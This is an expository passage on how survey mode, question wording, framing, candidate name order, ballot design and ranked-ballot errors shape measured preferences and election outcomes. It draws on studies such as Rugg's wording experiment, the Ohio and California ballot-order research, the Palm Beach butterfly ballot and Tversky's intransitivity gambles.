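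Comparisons between survey modes, such as telephone and internet, are harder to interpret than comparisons between wordings, because the mode affects who responds as well as what they say. *Does Survey Mode Still Matter* compares national surveys run at the same time in 2010 by internet, telephone and mail, with nearly identical questionnaires, and checks many answers against government records. The internet panel was about as accurate as the telephone survey, and the two differed little on political questions. So the shifts that Dillman and Christian describe may still affect any given question, but careful design can keep them small over a whole survey.

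Small changes in wording can move answers more than a change of survey mode. In 1941 Donald Rugg reported that 62% of Americans said no when asked whether the country should allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. Both answers support the same policy, but "forbid" sounds harsher, and support was 16 percentage points lower when the question used that word. Klein and colleagues found that the effect was larger in their samples than in Rugg's.

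### Frames in political debate

Political scientists use "framing" more broadly than psychologists do. The two versions of the disease problem are logically equivalent, but frames in a political debate can raise different considerations. For example, one side may present a rally by an extremist group as a question of free speech, and the other as a question of public safety. A person who weighs these considerations differently after reading a news story has not contradicted anything they said before. Framing effects of this type mix a change in how preferences are elicited with ordinary persuasion.

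Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing. On average, frames had medium-sized effects on people's attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on their behaviour. The effects were also small in the more realistic experiments, where people saw competing frames. The 50-point gap in the disease problem may therefore not carry over to elections, because voting is a behaviour and voters in a contested campaign seldom hear only one side.

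Competing frames can offset each other, but only if the two sides are about equally persuasive and reach about equally many people. Unlike independent errors, their effects don't average out just because the electorate is larger.

A contested campaign can also harden people's views. *Reality Bites* (Bechtel and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey experiment run in Switzerland during a heated referendum campaign on immigration. Voters who read arguments framed in different ways, or learned where the parties stood, moved further towards the side they already favoured, whichever position the frame supported. These shifts are still systematic, since a voter's party predicts their direction. But the two camps move in opposite directions, so the net effect on the total may be close to zero even though most people's answers have moved.

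### Is it reasonable to respond to a frame?

The usual conclusion about the disease problem rests on the principle that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same decision, which Tversky and Kahneman call description invariance in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*. Critics have questioned whether the problem's descriptions are equivalent. Some suggest that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the sure programme better than the researchers intended. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) made the wording more precise in *Exactly*, a post on their blog Data Colada, and the framing effect survived. Others have pointed out that the description of the sure programme omits some outcomes, since the "saved" version does not mention the people who die. But DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched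 and complete*, found the effect even when both options were described equally fully.

A deeper objection is that a speaker's choice of words can itself carry information. Someone who calls a cup half empty is probably also telling you that it used to be full. In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie had people roll a die six times and describe the result. When black came up three times, 83% of people described the result in terms of black if the die had one black side, but only 36% did so if it had five. This is evidence that speakers tend to mention what is more common than expected, so a listener who hears about black can reasonably infer that it came up unusually often.

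Two statements can therefore be logically equivalent without being what Sher and McKenzie call information equivalent. If speakers are more likely to choose wording A when some fact holds than when it does not, hearing A instead of B makes that fact more probable, by Bayes' theorem. For example, a treatment described by its death rate is more likely to have an unusually high death rate than one described by its survival rate. Someone who knows nothing else about typical death rates has a good reason to like the first treatment less and is not being inconsistent.

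There is less evidence for the disease problem. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full account of both programmes, asked which they preferred, and then had them describe the programmes to a committee. Of those who preferred the sure programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. A listener can therefore infer a fair amount about the speaker's preference from the wording. Suppose a committee member initially thinks the speaker is equally likely to prefer either programme. If the speaker says that the sure programme will save 200 people, the probability that the speaker prefers it rises to 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.48), or about 63%. If the speaker says that 400 people will die, it falls to 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.52), or about 27%.

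This inference justifies a change of choice only if the listener has some reason to trust the speaker's judgement. It also does not fit the original experiment closely. When speakers chose their own wording, they mostly described the gamble in terms of both lives saved and deaths, whereas each of Tversky and Kahneman's students saw both programmes described only in terms of lives saved or only in terms of deaths. Sher and McKenzie call their findings on risky choices preliminary.

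*How syntax promotes stereotypes* (Holmes, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether the people who notice what a speaker implies are the ones the frame affects. It used sentences such as "girls are just as good as boys at math", which sounds egalitarian but makes boys the standard of comparison. In the first experiment, with 597 people, some read a report containing that sentence and others read the same report with the groups swapped. People more often named boys as naturally better at mathematics when boys were the standard. On a separate test of reading such implications, those whose answers followed the frame averaged 80% and the others 70%. The difference is modest, but it goes against the view that only inattentive people respond to frames. The study also found that people could notice the implication and reject it, especially when it expressed a stereotype.

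The objection changes what a shift in answers means, but it does not make the shift random. If thousands of voters read the same sentence and draw the same inference, their answers move together whether or not the inference is sound. Whether it is sound does affect which answers count as errors. When a wording carries real information, the people who respond to it have learned something, and a good voting rule should treat their new answers as correct. When it carries none, one of the two answers must be a mistake, but the data don't identify which. Tversky and Kahneman concede that in the disease problem it is not obvious which preference a person who has seen both versions should give up. A model that starts from a voter's true ranking and adds errors has to assume that this ranking exists before anyone words the question.

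## Do the order and wording of a ballot change votes?

People may take more care over a real vote than over a survey question, so survey evidence cannot settle whether order and wording move elections. Researchers cannot randomly assign ballots in a real election, but some election laws do nearly the same thing by requiring candidates' names to appear in a different order in different places, out of fairness to the candidates. This creates a natural experiment in which voters see the same candidates on the same day in different orders.

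Without that variation, the effect of ballot order is hard to measure. Most ballots used to list candidates alphabetically, so a candidate at the top also had a name from early in the alphabet. Miller and Krosnick (1998), in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes*, point out that voters may favor such names regardless of their position on the ballot. People tend to like their own initials, and in Columbus, Ohio, more people had surnames from the first half of the alphabet, which filled 655 pages of the telephone book against 374 for the second half.

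### Ohio's rotating names

Ohio rotates the order of candidates' names from one precinct to the next. A precinct is a small area whose voters share a polling place. If Adams, Baker and Clark are running, voters in one precinct see them in that order. In the next precinct on the official list, Adams moves to the bottom, so the order is Baker, Clark, Adams. In the one after that it is Clark, Adams, Baker, and then the cycle repeats. The three groups of precincts should be alike except for the order of the names. Miller and Krosnick checked this by comparing the groups' turnout and numbers of registered voters. Two of the 159 comparisons showed a significant difference, fewer than the eight or so expected by chance.

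They then used the 1992 returns for 118 races in Ohio's three largest counties to compare each candidate's share of the vote when listed first with the same candidate's share when listed last. In 57 of the races (48%), order made a difference too large to put down to chance, and it nearly always favoured the candidate listed first. The average gain in those races was about 2.5 percentage points.

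The effect of name order was larger when the ballot did not show the candidates' parties, when newspapers had paid the race little attention, and when many voters left the race blank. For George Bush and Bill Clinton, the main presidential candidates that year, it was less than half a point in every county and could have been due to chance. For two seats on the Ohio Supreme Court, it was about 5 points in Franklin County and smaller elsewhere. If every precinct had used the same order, the choice of order would have changed the winner in four of the 118 races.

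Miller and Krosnick's explanation is that voters mostly look for reasons to support a candidate and think less about each name as they go down the list. Voters who know nothing about a race may settle for the first acceptable name. Both habits should make name order matter most where voters know least, which fits the results. But tired voters should also rely more on order towards the end of a long ballot, and the effect was smaller there.

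### California's alphabet lottery

In 1975 California's Supreme Court struck down a law that put incumbents first on the ballot. The state now draws the letters of the alphabet by lottery before each election and orders candidates' names by the result. In statewide races the drawn order applies in the first of 80 legislative districts, and the names then rotate from district to district. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used this lottery to study 473 candidates in elections from 1978 to 2002. The table shows the average gain from being listed first, in percentage points.

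| Candidates | General elections | Primaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democrats | 0.05 | 1.89 |
| Republicans | −0.06 | 2.16 |
| Libertarians | 0.23 | 6.59 |
| Nonpartisan | 1.95 | 3.44 |

In general elections, being listed first has close to zero effect on the vote for the two major parties. The margin of error is about one point either way, so there could be a small effect, but not one as large as those found in many Ohio races. Primaries are different because all the candidates belong to the same party, so the party label doesn't help voters choose between them. In 7 of 59 primary races, the gain from being listed first may have been larger than the winner's margin over the runner-up.

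Ho and Imai also re-examined a 2003 finding by Krosnick, Miller and Tichy that George W. Bush's share of the California vote in 2000 was more than 9 points higher where he was listed first than where he was listed last. California holds only one draw per election to set the order of names, then rotates the names across its 80 districts in a fixed way. With seven candidates, Bush was listed first in only eleven or twelve districts, and these happened to have more registered Republicans than the districts where he was listed last. Voters had registered before the election, so the order of the names could not have caused that difference. When Ho and Imai compared the first position with all the other positions together, the gap fell to about one point and was no longer statistically significant.

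Such an accident is much less likely in the Ohio data, because each order appeared in dozens or hundreds of precincts. The two studies' results also agree for presidential candidates but differ for the US Senate, where the Ohio study found clear effects for the two major-party candidates in Franklin County but not in the other two counties.

### Races that few voters follow

California's local elections use the random alphabet too, but without rotation. Every voter in a city sees the same order, so researchers cannot compare one candidate's results in different positions. Meredith and Salant (2012), in *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, compared races instead, using 7,846 elections for city councils, school boards and community colleges. If order made no difference, each position on the ballot would produce about the same number of winners. In 523 of the races, five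 candidates competed for two seats:

| Position on the ballot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winners expected | 209 | 209 | 209 | 209 | 209 |
| Actual winners | 247 | 213 | 200 | 174 | 212 |

Across all races, candidates listed first won 55.1% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected by chance. The chance rate is so high because many of these elections fill several seats. Meredith and Salant calculate that candidates listed first win about one in ten of the elections they would otherwise lose. Most of the corresponding losses fell on candidates in the middle of the list.

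In their data on races with several seats, the second candidate listed was about 7 points less likely to win than the first. If voters simply took the first acceptable names, these two candidates should do equally well, because a voter with two votes has to read at least as far as the second name. Settling for an acceptable name may therefore be part of the explanation, but it cannot be all of it.

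Two newer studies use larger samples. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard 2025) covers 29,076 California local elections from 1995 to 2021. Among races with the same number of candidates, being listed first adds 1.3 to 1.5 points of vote share. This raises the chance of winning by about 5 points, because many local races are close. The raw gap is much larger, with first-listed candidates receiving 33% of the vote and the others 22.9%. Most of that gap arises because first-listed candidates come disproportionately from small fields, where everyone's share is large. Half the candidates in a two-person race are listed first, compared with one in eight in an eight-person race.

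Firoozi and Carney (2025), in *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government*, estimate a gain of 1.5 points from more than 23,000 elections. All three studies of local elections use the same state archive, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The larger samples are more useful for showing where the effect occurs. Firoozi and Carney estimate that it is near zero in races for mayor and as high as 4 points for offices such as school superintendent. Freeder and colleagues also find no significant effect for mayors.

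How much a candidate gains from being listed first depends partly on who they are and what else the ballot says about them. Californian ballots show each candidate's occupation, and Firoozi and Carney find that coming first helps incumbents about three times as much as other candidates. It also helps teachers and other educators running for education posts nearly twice as much as their rivals. Among non-incumbents, Freeder and colleagues find a larger gain for non-white candidates (1.9 points) than for white ones (1.2 points). A model with a single error rate for all candidates would not capture these differences.

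Studies in other states also found that ballot order affects votes. Koppell and Steen, in *The Effects of Ballot Position on Election Outcomes*, studied New York City's 1998 Democratic primary, where candidates did best when listed first in 71 of 79 contests. In 7 of those, the advantage of being listed first exceeded the winning margin. MacInnis, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Candidate name order effects in New Hampshire*, also found that first-listed candidates gain. A study of Texas primaries, described in Democracy Docket's *How Ballot Design Impacts Election Results*, found effects of one or two points in prominent races and up to ten in others.

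These gains are systematic shifts when all voters get the same ballot, as in California's local elections, but rotating the order of names spreads them roughly equally among the candidates.

### When voters rank the candidates

Some places ask voters to rank candidates, which gives researchers data much closer to the preference profiles of social choice theory. Most of these places count the ballots by instant runoff. This rule eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, transfers those ballots to the next choice marked on them, and repeats until a candidate has a majority.

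*Analyzing Ballot Order Effects When Voters Rank Candidates* (Atsusaka, 2024) reports an experiment in which 258 people in Oakland and 354 in Alaska ranked the real candidates in their 2022 elections, with the names in random order. Of 264 estimated effects of a candidate's position, 91% were not statistically significant, and the rest formed no consistent pattern. With samples this small, the experiment would probably have missed effects of one or two points, the usual size in Californian elections.

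Atsusaka found clearer signs of another habit, which the paper calls pattern ranking. A ranked ballot is often a grid with a row for each candidate and a column for each rank, and some people seem to fill it in to make a shape. The most common shape is a diagonal, where the top name gets rank 1, the next name rank 2, and so on. Australians call this the donkey vote.

Listing the names in random order makes this habit visible. With four candidates, there are 24 ways to write the numbers 1 to 4 down the page. If the names appear in random order and everyone ranks by preference, each sequence should turn up about equally often, however popular the candidates are, because a voter's favourite is equally likely to be in any row. In the Alaska survey, the sequences were far from equally common, and 1, 2, 3, 4 was the most conspicuously overrepresented. Some of this may reflect careless answers to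 survey questions that ask for rankings.

Atsusaka studied real votes from Alaska, which rotates the order of candidates' names across its 40 state house districts. In the 2022 Senate race, the names ran Chesbro, Kelley, Murkowski, Tshibaka in every fourth district. If nobody cast donkey votes, which rank candidates in the order listed, that ranking should be about as common there as elsewhere. It was more common there, and the same was true of the other three ballot orders in the districts that used them. The differences suggest that 0.6% to 3% of the ballots that ranked all four candidates were donkey votes. This estimate assumes that the districts would otherwise have voted alike, which Atsusaka says needs more testing.

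Rotating the order of candidates doesn't fully remove the bias from donkey votes. Suppose equal numbers of voters see the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Donkey voters then give each candidate the same number of first places. But three of the four orders put A above B, three put B above C, three put C above D and three put D above A, so the donkey votes form a Condorcet cycle. If 2% of voters cast them, 1.5% of voters put A above B for this reason and 0.5% put B above A, which adds one percentage point to A's lead over B. Printing all 24 orders equally often would remove this bias, although the donkey votes would still dilute the real preferences.

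*Anchor-proofness in Voting with Ranked Ballots* (2026), a theoretical paper, examines which voting rules are unaffected by the order in which options are presented. In its model, voters judge each option against those they have already seen, but they always rank their true favourite first. Under these assumptions, the only ranking rules that order cannot influence are those that use only first choices. The election studies cast doubt on the assumption about favourites. In obscure races where voters cast a single vote, the order of the names changes whom some people choose, so order could also influence a rule that counts only first choices.

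Voters also make mistakes on ranked ballots. They give two candidates the same rank (an overvote), skip a rank, or rank one candidate more than once. Stephen Pettigrew and Dylan Radley found that nearly one voter in twenty makes at least one such mistake in a typical ranked race, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. Most of these ballots still count. Officials reject 0.35% in the first round and 0.53% by the last.

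Penn Today's *Ranked ‘avoid’* reports from the same research that votes in ranked races are nearly ten times more likely to be rejected for an improper mark than votes in other races. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Deficiencies in Recent Research on Ranked Choice Voting Ballot Error Rates* argues that the voter's intention is clear on most mismarked ballots, and that any extra errors should be weighed against the votes that ranking keeps from being wasted. Bartola's *Ranked Choice Voting Reduces Ballot Errors and Inequities, New Study Shows* describes an online experiment with 6,000 people, which suggests that ranked ballots may lead to fewer voided votes. However, Bartola writes for FairVote, which campaigns for ranked voting, and a simulated online election is a weaker test than real ballots.

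The effect of a marking mistake also depends on the law. *The Instant Runoff Voting Patchwork* (2025) explains that American jurisdictions treat overvotes, skipped ranks and repeated candidates differently, so the same marks can count as a valid ranking in one city and not in another.

### Testing a referendum question

A referendum has no candidates to rotate, and every voter reads the same question, so any bias from the wording favors the same side across the whole country. In the United Kingdom, the Electoral Commission, an independent body that oversees elections, assesses proposed questions by interviewing the public, holding focus groups and consulting plain-language experts.

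Before Scotland's 2014 independence referendum, the Scottish Government proposed the question "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" The Electoral Commission concluded that "Do you agree" could lead people towards yes and recommended "Should Scotland be an independent country?" instead. The government accepted the change.

For the 2016 referendum on European Union membership, the government's bill asked "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with the answers yes and no. The Electoral Commission was concerned that the question was unbalanced because it mentioned only one of the two outcomes. It recommended adding "or leave the European Union" and replacing yes and no with "Remain a member of the European Union" and "Leave the European Union". Parliament adopted this version.

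Interviews and focus groups can show that a question sounds slanted, but they cannot measure how many votes the slant would change. Researchers would have to give each version to a random half of a large sample to measure that. Scotland voted no by about 55% to 45%, so only a large effect could have changed the result. The UK voted to leave the EU by 51.9% to 48.1%, so a wording that moved 2% of voters from leave to remain would have reversed the result, but nobody knows whether the rejected question would have done so.

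The survey experiment in *When Does Ballot Language Influence Voter Choices?* (Burnett and Kogan, 2015) found that different descriptions of the same ballot measure changed how people voted on it. The wording had much less influence when people also learned which prominent interest groups had endorsed each side. Similarly, the order of candidates matters least when voters can rely on a party label or a familiar name. The experiment also suggests that wording matters less for a question that follows a long national campaign than for an obscure local measure.

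### The butterfly ballot

The best-known ballot layout error occurred in Palm Beach County, Florida, in the 2000 presidential election. To fit all the candidates in large type, the county's ballot listed them on two facing pages, with one column of punch holes down the middle. Voters called it the butterfly ballot. George W. Bush was first and Al Gore second on the left-hand page, and Pat Buchanan of the Reform Party was first on the right-hand page. The holes alternated between the pages, so the top hole was for Bush, the second for Buchanan and the third for Gore.

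Gore loses votes and Bush does not if their supporters read only the left-hand page and assume that the holes are in the same order as the names. Bush supporters punch the first hole, which is correct, but Gore supporters punch the second hole, which is a vote for Buchanan.

Wand and colleagues (2001), in *The Butterfly Did It*, concluded that the layout led more than 2,000 Democratic voters to choose Buchanan by mistake. Bush's certified margin in Florida was 537 votes. They had to rule out the possibility that Buchanan was simply popular in the county, and several comparisons count against it:

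- Of 3,053 American counties with Buchanan on the ballot, Palm Beach had the most anomalous excess of votes for him.
- Absentee voters in the county used a different ballot, and Buchanan's share was four times higher among those who voted on election day. No other Florida county showed a significant difference.
- His election-day votes tended to come from Democratic precincts and from people who chose the Democrat for the Senate. This was not true of other Reform candidates.

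Other voters punched two holes, which voided their ballots. *The Palm Beach Post* reviewed these ballots in 2001 and counted 5,330 with holes for both Gore and Buchanan, and 1,631 for both Bush and Buchanan. Gore's larger support in the county explains only part of this gap. He received about 270,000 valid votes there and Bush about 153,000, so the double punches were equal to about 2% of Gore's valid votes and 1% of Bush's. No one can be certain what each of these voters intended, but few are likely to have wanted Buchanan.

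These voters made their mistakes separately and in private, but the errors mainly hurt one candidate because everyone used the same ballot.

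## How reliable are rankings and repeated pairwise choices?

Voters in Palm Beach County had to pick only one candidate for president, but thousands marked the wrong name. Ranking candidates requires more of voters, and rules such as Borda and majority comparison use every position in the ranking, so errors anywhere on the ballot can affect the result.

### Rankings unrelated to preference

Some people answer a ranking question without consulting their preferences. Donkey voters do this, as do people who zigzag across the grid or leave a drag-and-drop list in its original order. Atsusaka and Kim, in *Addressing Measurement Errors in Ranking Questions for the Social Sciences*, call these random responses, even though the marks may follow a pattern.

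Atsusaka and Kim studied how common such responses are and how much they distort results. They asked 1,082 American adults to rank four sources of identity (political party, race, gender and religion) by importance, and showed each person the four in a new random order. With this randomisation, donkey votes and other careless patterns produce all 24 rankings equally often across the whole sample. They still bias the results, but in a known direction, towards what would appear if people were indifferent.

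To find the size of the bias, Atsusaka and Kim added an anchor question, which is a ranking question with a known correct answer. People had to order household, neighbourhood, city or town, and state from smallest to largest, again from a shuffled list. Of the 1,082 people, 754 (69.7%) got it right, though a few of them must have been lucky, since a random response is correct one time in 24. If r is the share of random responses and everyone else answers correctly, then

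share correct = (1 − r) + r/24.

Solving for r gives 0.303 / 0.958, or 31.6%. Atsusaka and Kim then assume that the identity question had the same share of random responses as the anchor question next to it. They don't have to assume that the same people answered both questions randomly.

A quarter of random responses put party first regardless of what respondents think of parties, and the random responses that do so make up about 8% of the sample. In the raw data, party looks roughly as important to people as race. After the random responses are subtracted, few people rank party first, and it falls clearly behind race. The gap in average rank between gender, the most important item, and party, the least important, becomes 1.55 times as large. The correction also strengthens the link between ideology and how people rank the items. For a 40-year-old white male independent, moving from the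 most conservative to the most liberal position raises the predicted chance of the ranking "gender, race, party, religion" by 16 points in the raw data and by 25 points after correction.

The 31.6% figure is less certain than it looks, because Atsusaka and Kim got different estimates from other checks on the same people. Two standard attention checks, placed earlier in the survey, put the share of random responses at 14% to 15%. Asking the identity question twice gave 34%. Two other anchor questions, one asking for alphabetical order and one for an order spelled out in the instructions, gave 58% and 49%, perhaps because people took them for trick questions. The main anchor may also overstate the share, because it counts someone who carefully ranked the communities from largest to smallest as a random responder.

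Removing careless respondents is not a good alternative. Only 36.5% of those who failed the first attention check also failed the second, so many people are careless for only part of a survey. When Atsusaka and Kim dropped everyone who failed a check, the average ranks were almost the same as in the raw data.

Voters are probably more careful than survey respondents. In the identity survey, 8.8% of people ranked the items in the order shown, 4.6 points more than the 4.2% expected if nobody responded at random. The comparable estimate for Alaska's ranked ballots, from Atsusaka's study of ballot order, is 0.6% to 3%. Voters who don't want to rank every candidate can also leave the lower ranks blank, which the survey did not allow.

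If every ballot listed the candidates in its own random order, random responses would shrink majorities without reversing them in a large electorate. If 60% of careful voters preferred one candidate to a rival, that candidate would get about 57% of all votes between the two at the survey's rate of random responses. The better estimate of opinion is 57% if the careless voters are indifferent, and 60% if they have the same preferences as everyone else but failed to express them.

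### Choices that do not form a ranking

Pairwise questions can reveal cycles, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. A ranked ballot hides this kind of inconsistency because it makes the voter put the options in order. Three options give three pairs and eight possible sets of answers. Six of these match a ranking and two are cycles, so someone who chose at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

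Lee, Amir and Ariely (2009, *In Search of Homo Economicus*) counted such cycles in five experiments with small electronic gadgets, including a pen with a built-in FM radio. People studied each gadget's name, picture and description for as long as they liked. They then saw every pair in random order (28 pairs for eight gadgets, 45 for ten) and picked one gadget from each.

The experiments tested the idea that people choose more consistently when they rely on feeling than when they deliberate. Some conditions used pictures instead of names, or colour photographs instead of black-and-white ones, which was meant to encourage feeling. In another experiment, people first described either two or ten occasions when trusting their feelings had worked out well. Ten are hard to think of, which was supposed to lower their trust in their feelings. In the last experiment, people had to remember a three-digit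 or a ten-digit number while choosing, and the longer number left less capacity for deliberation.

| Participants | Gadgets | Average cycles per person | Cycles if choosing at random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 534 online | 10 | Names 4.6, pictures 2.7 | 30 |
| 75 students | 8 | Names 1.4, names and pictures 1.2, pictures 0.4 | 14 |
| 88 students | 10 | Black and white 2.2, colour 1.1 | 30 |
| 202 online | 10 | Low trust: names 6.3, pictures 2.5. High trust: names 3.7, pictures 2.3 | 30 |
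| 40 students | 8 | Three digits 1.9, ten digits 0.7 | 14 |

The last column follows from the one-in-four rule, since eight gadgets contain 56 sets of three and ten contain 120.

In each experiment, the condition meant to encourage feeling produced fewer cycles, but several of the differences were only just statistically significant and the student samples were small. The same team ran all five experiments with the same gadgets, so the agreement between them is not independent confirmation. It is unclear whether anyone else has repeated the work. For voting, the low overall rate of cycles is more useful than the differences between conditions, since only about 5% of the sets of three formed a cycle even in the worst condition.

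That is fewer than the flip rates on repeated questions would suggest. Suppose a person has a fixed ranking, A over B over C, and gets each pair wrong with probability e, independently. A cycle can arise in two ways. Either only the answer about A and C is wrong, with probability (1 − e)²e, or that answer is right and the other two are wrong, with probability e²(1 − e). Adding these gives

chance of a cycle = e(1 − e),

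which is exactly half the flip rate. A flip rate of 23% would therefore turn 11.5% of the sets into cycles, or about 14 cycles among ten gadgets. Lee and colleagues found between one and six.

People may be surer about gadgets than about invented candidates, or their errors may fall mostly on close pairs. Suppose a person gets A and B wrong 20% of the time, and B and C wrong 20% of the time, but never puts C above A. The average flip rate over the three pairs is then 21%, but only 4% of the sets of three answers are cycles. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking never creates a cycle by itself, because the answers still fit a slightly different ranking. A cycle count therefore misses the errors that are easiest to make and overcounts rare ones. With ten gadgets, one wrong answer about the best and the worst creates eight cycles.

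Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, make a similar criticism of cycle counting and list the gadget study among those that rely on it. In their example with 102 numbered shapes, reversing one answer creates either one cycle or 100, depending on the pair.

### Can one person have a Condorcet cycle?

Lee and colleagues set out to measure cycles that come from unstable evaluations, and left aside cycles that people produce systematically. The best-known evidence for systematic cycles is older. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, designed five gambles in which a better chance of winning always came with a smaller prize:

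| Gamble | a | b | c | d | e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of winning | 7/24 | 8/24 | 9/24 | 10/24 | 11/24 |
| Prize | $5.00 | $4.75 | $4.50 | $4.25 | $4.00 |
| Average payoff | $1.46 | $1.58 | $1.69 | $1.77 | $1.83 |

People saw the chances as shaded sectors on a disc, with no numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to ignore these small differences and choose the bigger prize, preferring a to b, b to c, c to d and d to e. Between a and e the difference in chances is too large to ignore, so the same people would choose e. He compares this to an employer who hires the more intelligent applicant unless the test scores are within three points, and then hires the more experienced one. The rule is sensible for each pair but can lead to a cycle.

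Eighteen Harvard students took a preliminary test, and Tversky invited back the eight who showed signs of circular preferences. Over five weekly sessions, each saw every pair of options twenty times. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. A fixed ranking with independent errors does not explain this, because if each error is less than 50% likely, the more frequent choice in each pair should follow the ranking.

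Weak stochastic transitivity requires that if someone chooses x over y at least half the time and y over z at least half the time, they also choose x over z at least half the time. Five of the eight students in Tversky's experiment violated it by more than chance would explain. When Tversky described transitivity to the students, they were almost certain that their own preferences satisfied it. He had selected these eight because they showed intransitive choices, so the experiment is evidence that such cycles can occur, but not that they are common.

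Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reply that a person can violate weak stochastic transitivity without ever having a cyclic preference. They imagine a professor who meets a student three times a week and always picks the meeting place nearest to where she has just taught. On Mondays her order is A, B, C, on Wednesdays B, C, A and on Fridays C, A, B. Over many weeks of pairwise choices, she picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Her ranking on any given day is transitive. The cycle appears only in the totals, as Condorcet's cycle does with three blocks of voters.

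Changing rankings can't produce every pattern, however. Whenever a person prefers x to y and y to z, they must also prefer x to z. So the share of the time they prefer x to z must be at least

(share for x over y) + (share for y over z) − 1.

If someone's choices come from a mixture of rankings, and they choose A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, they must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. A figure of 70% would satisfy weak stochastic transitivity but could not come from any mixture of rankings. The student in Tversky's experiment chose a over c 70% of the time and c over e 60% of the time, which requires choosing a over e at least 30% of the time. The student did so only 15% of the time, or in 3 choices out of 20 when the minimum was 6. With so few choices per pair, that gap could easily be chance. Regenwetter and colleagues applied this kind of test to many sets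 of data, some from experiments designed to produce cycles, and found violations about as often as expected from the test's 5% error rate.

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, criticizes their model for assuming that a person draws a ranking at random from the mixture for every choice. Someone who uses one ranking for a whole session and another the following week would not fit that assumption.

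Attempts to repeat Tversky's experiment have had mixed results. Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, cite a successful replication from 1978 and conclude that systematic cycles occur, but only in unusual circumstances. *Risky decision making* (2016) describes three later attempts that did not reproduce the pattern. Ranyard, Taylor and colleagues, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, reviewed six replications and found that many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a person who violates weak stochastic transitivity may still be choosing from ordinary rankings that change. Tversky designed his gambles to provoke cycles, so cycles are probably even rarer among voters choosing between candidates.

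The professor's case is more awkward for voting. If her rankings were ballots, none would contain an error, but a noise model would have no single ranking to start from.

In many noise models, including the Mallows model, people order two options more reliably the further apart the options are in their ranking. Rieskamp and colleagues review many experiments in which this fails. One used three gambles: a 29% chance of $3, a 5% chance of $17.50 and a 9% chance of $9.70. People chose the first over the second 59% of the time and the second over the third 72% of the time. Under these models, they should have chosen the first over the third at least 72% of the time, but they did so only 51% of the time. The second and third gambles have similar chances of winning, so the difference in prizes stands out and the choice is easier. Reliability therefore depends on how easily people can compare two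 options as well as on how far apart they rank them.

### Are lower ranks noisier?

Intuitively, people would be surest of their favourite and less careful further down the ranking. For a long time the main evidence for this came from the rank-ordered logit, a statistical model economists use to analyse rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the person picks a favourite from all the options, then from those that remain, and so on. The model gives each option a score and adds a random amount that varies from person to person. Larger gaps between the scores make the choices more predictable.

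If people report lower ranks as carefully as first places, including the lower ranks should make the scores more precise without changing them much. But in many studies since 1982, the scores have tended to move closer together as researchers add lower ranks. Many researchers concluded that people found ranking tiring or confusing and filled in the lower ranks somewhat carelessly.

Yan and Yoo (2014), in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*, found the same symptom in simulated people who make no mistakes. These people always rank three options exactly by their value to them, but the random part of that value does not follow the distribution the logit assumes. In one example, of every 96 people, 64 put option 1 first, 25 put option 2 first and 7 put option 3 first. The logit assumes that removing the winner leaves the odds between the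 others unchanged. So among the 25 who chose option 2, it predicts that options 1 and 3 come second in the ratio 64 to 7, which would put option 1 second for about 22 or 23 people, but only 20 rank it second. People who put option 2 first tend to value option 1 unusually little, which is partly why they did not put it first.

The model treats these second choices as closer to random than the first choices, although every one of them is accurate. In simulations with 500 people and another common distribution, the normal, a standard test for inconsistent ranking gave a false alarm 78% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. The estimates also made the random part of second choices look about one and a half times as large as that of first choices. Yan and Yoo's result means that shrinking scores aren't good evidence that people rank the bottom of a list carelessly, but it doesn't establish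 that they rank it carefully.

More direct evidence comes from Robinson, Ahrenshop and Kosmidis (2026), in *Ranked-choice conjoint experiments*. They asked 2,837 people to rank made-up candidates for the US House of Representatives, in sets of two, four or six depending on the group. Afterwards, people chose between two of the candidates they had already ranked. This choice contradicted the earlier ranking for 13% of people in the group that ranked pairs and about 22% in the groups that ranked four or six, with no detectable difference between those two groups.

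The rise from 13% to 22% suggests that ranking a longer list adds some error. Part of the rise may come from the change of task, because the groups with longer lists first ranked candidates and then chose between two, while the group with pairs chose both times. The lower ranks still seem to hold some information. People also rated how likely they would be to vote for each candidate, from 0 to 100. The table shows how closely each person's rankings matched those ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

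| Candidates per set | Full ranking | First place only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 0.65 | 0.43 |

With longer lists, the full ranking matched the ratings much better than first places alone, so the lower positions also contain information about preferences. But the ratings came from the same people in the same survey, and some may have adjusted their ratings to fit the ranking they had just given. Robinson and colleagues also found that candidates shown lower on the screen tended to receive worse ranks, an order effect like the one in California's local elections.

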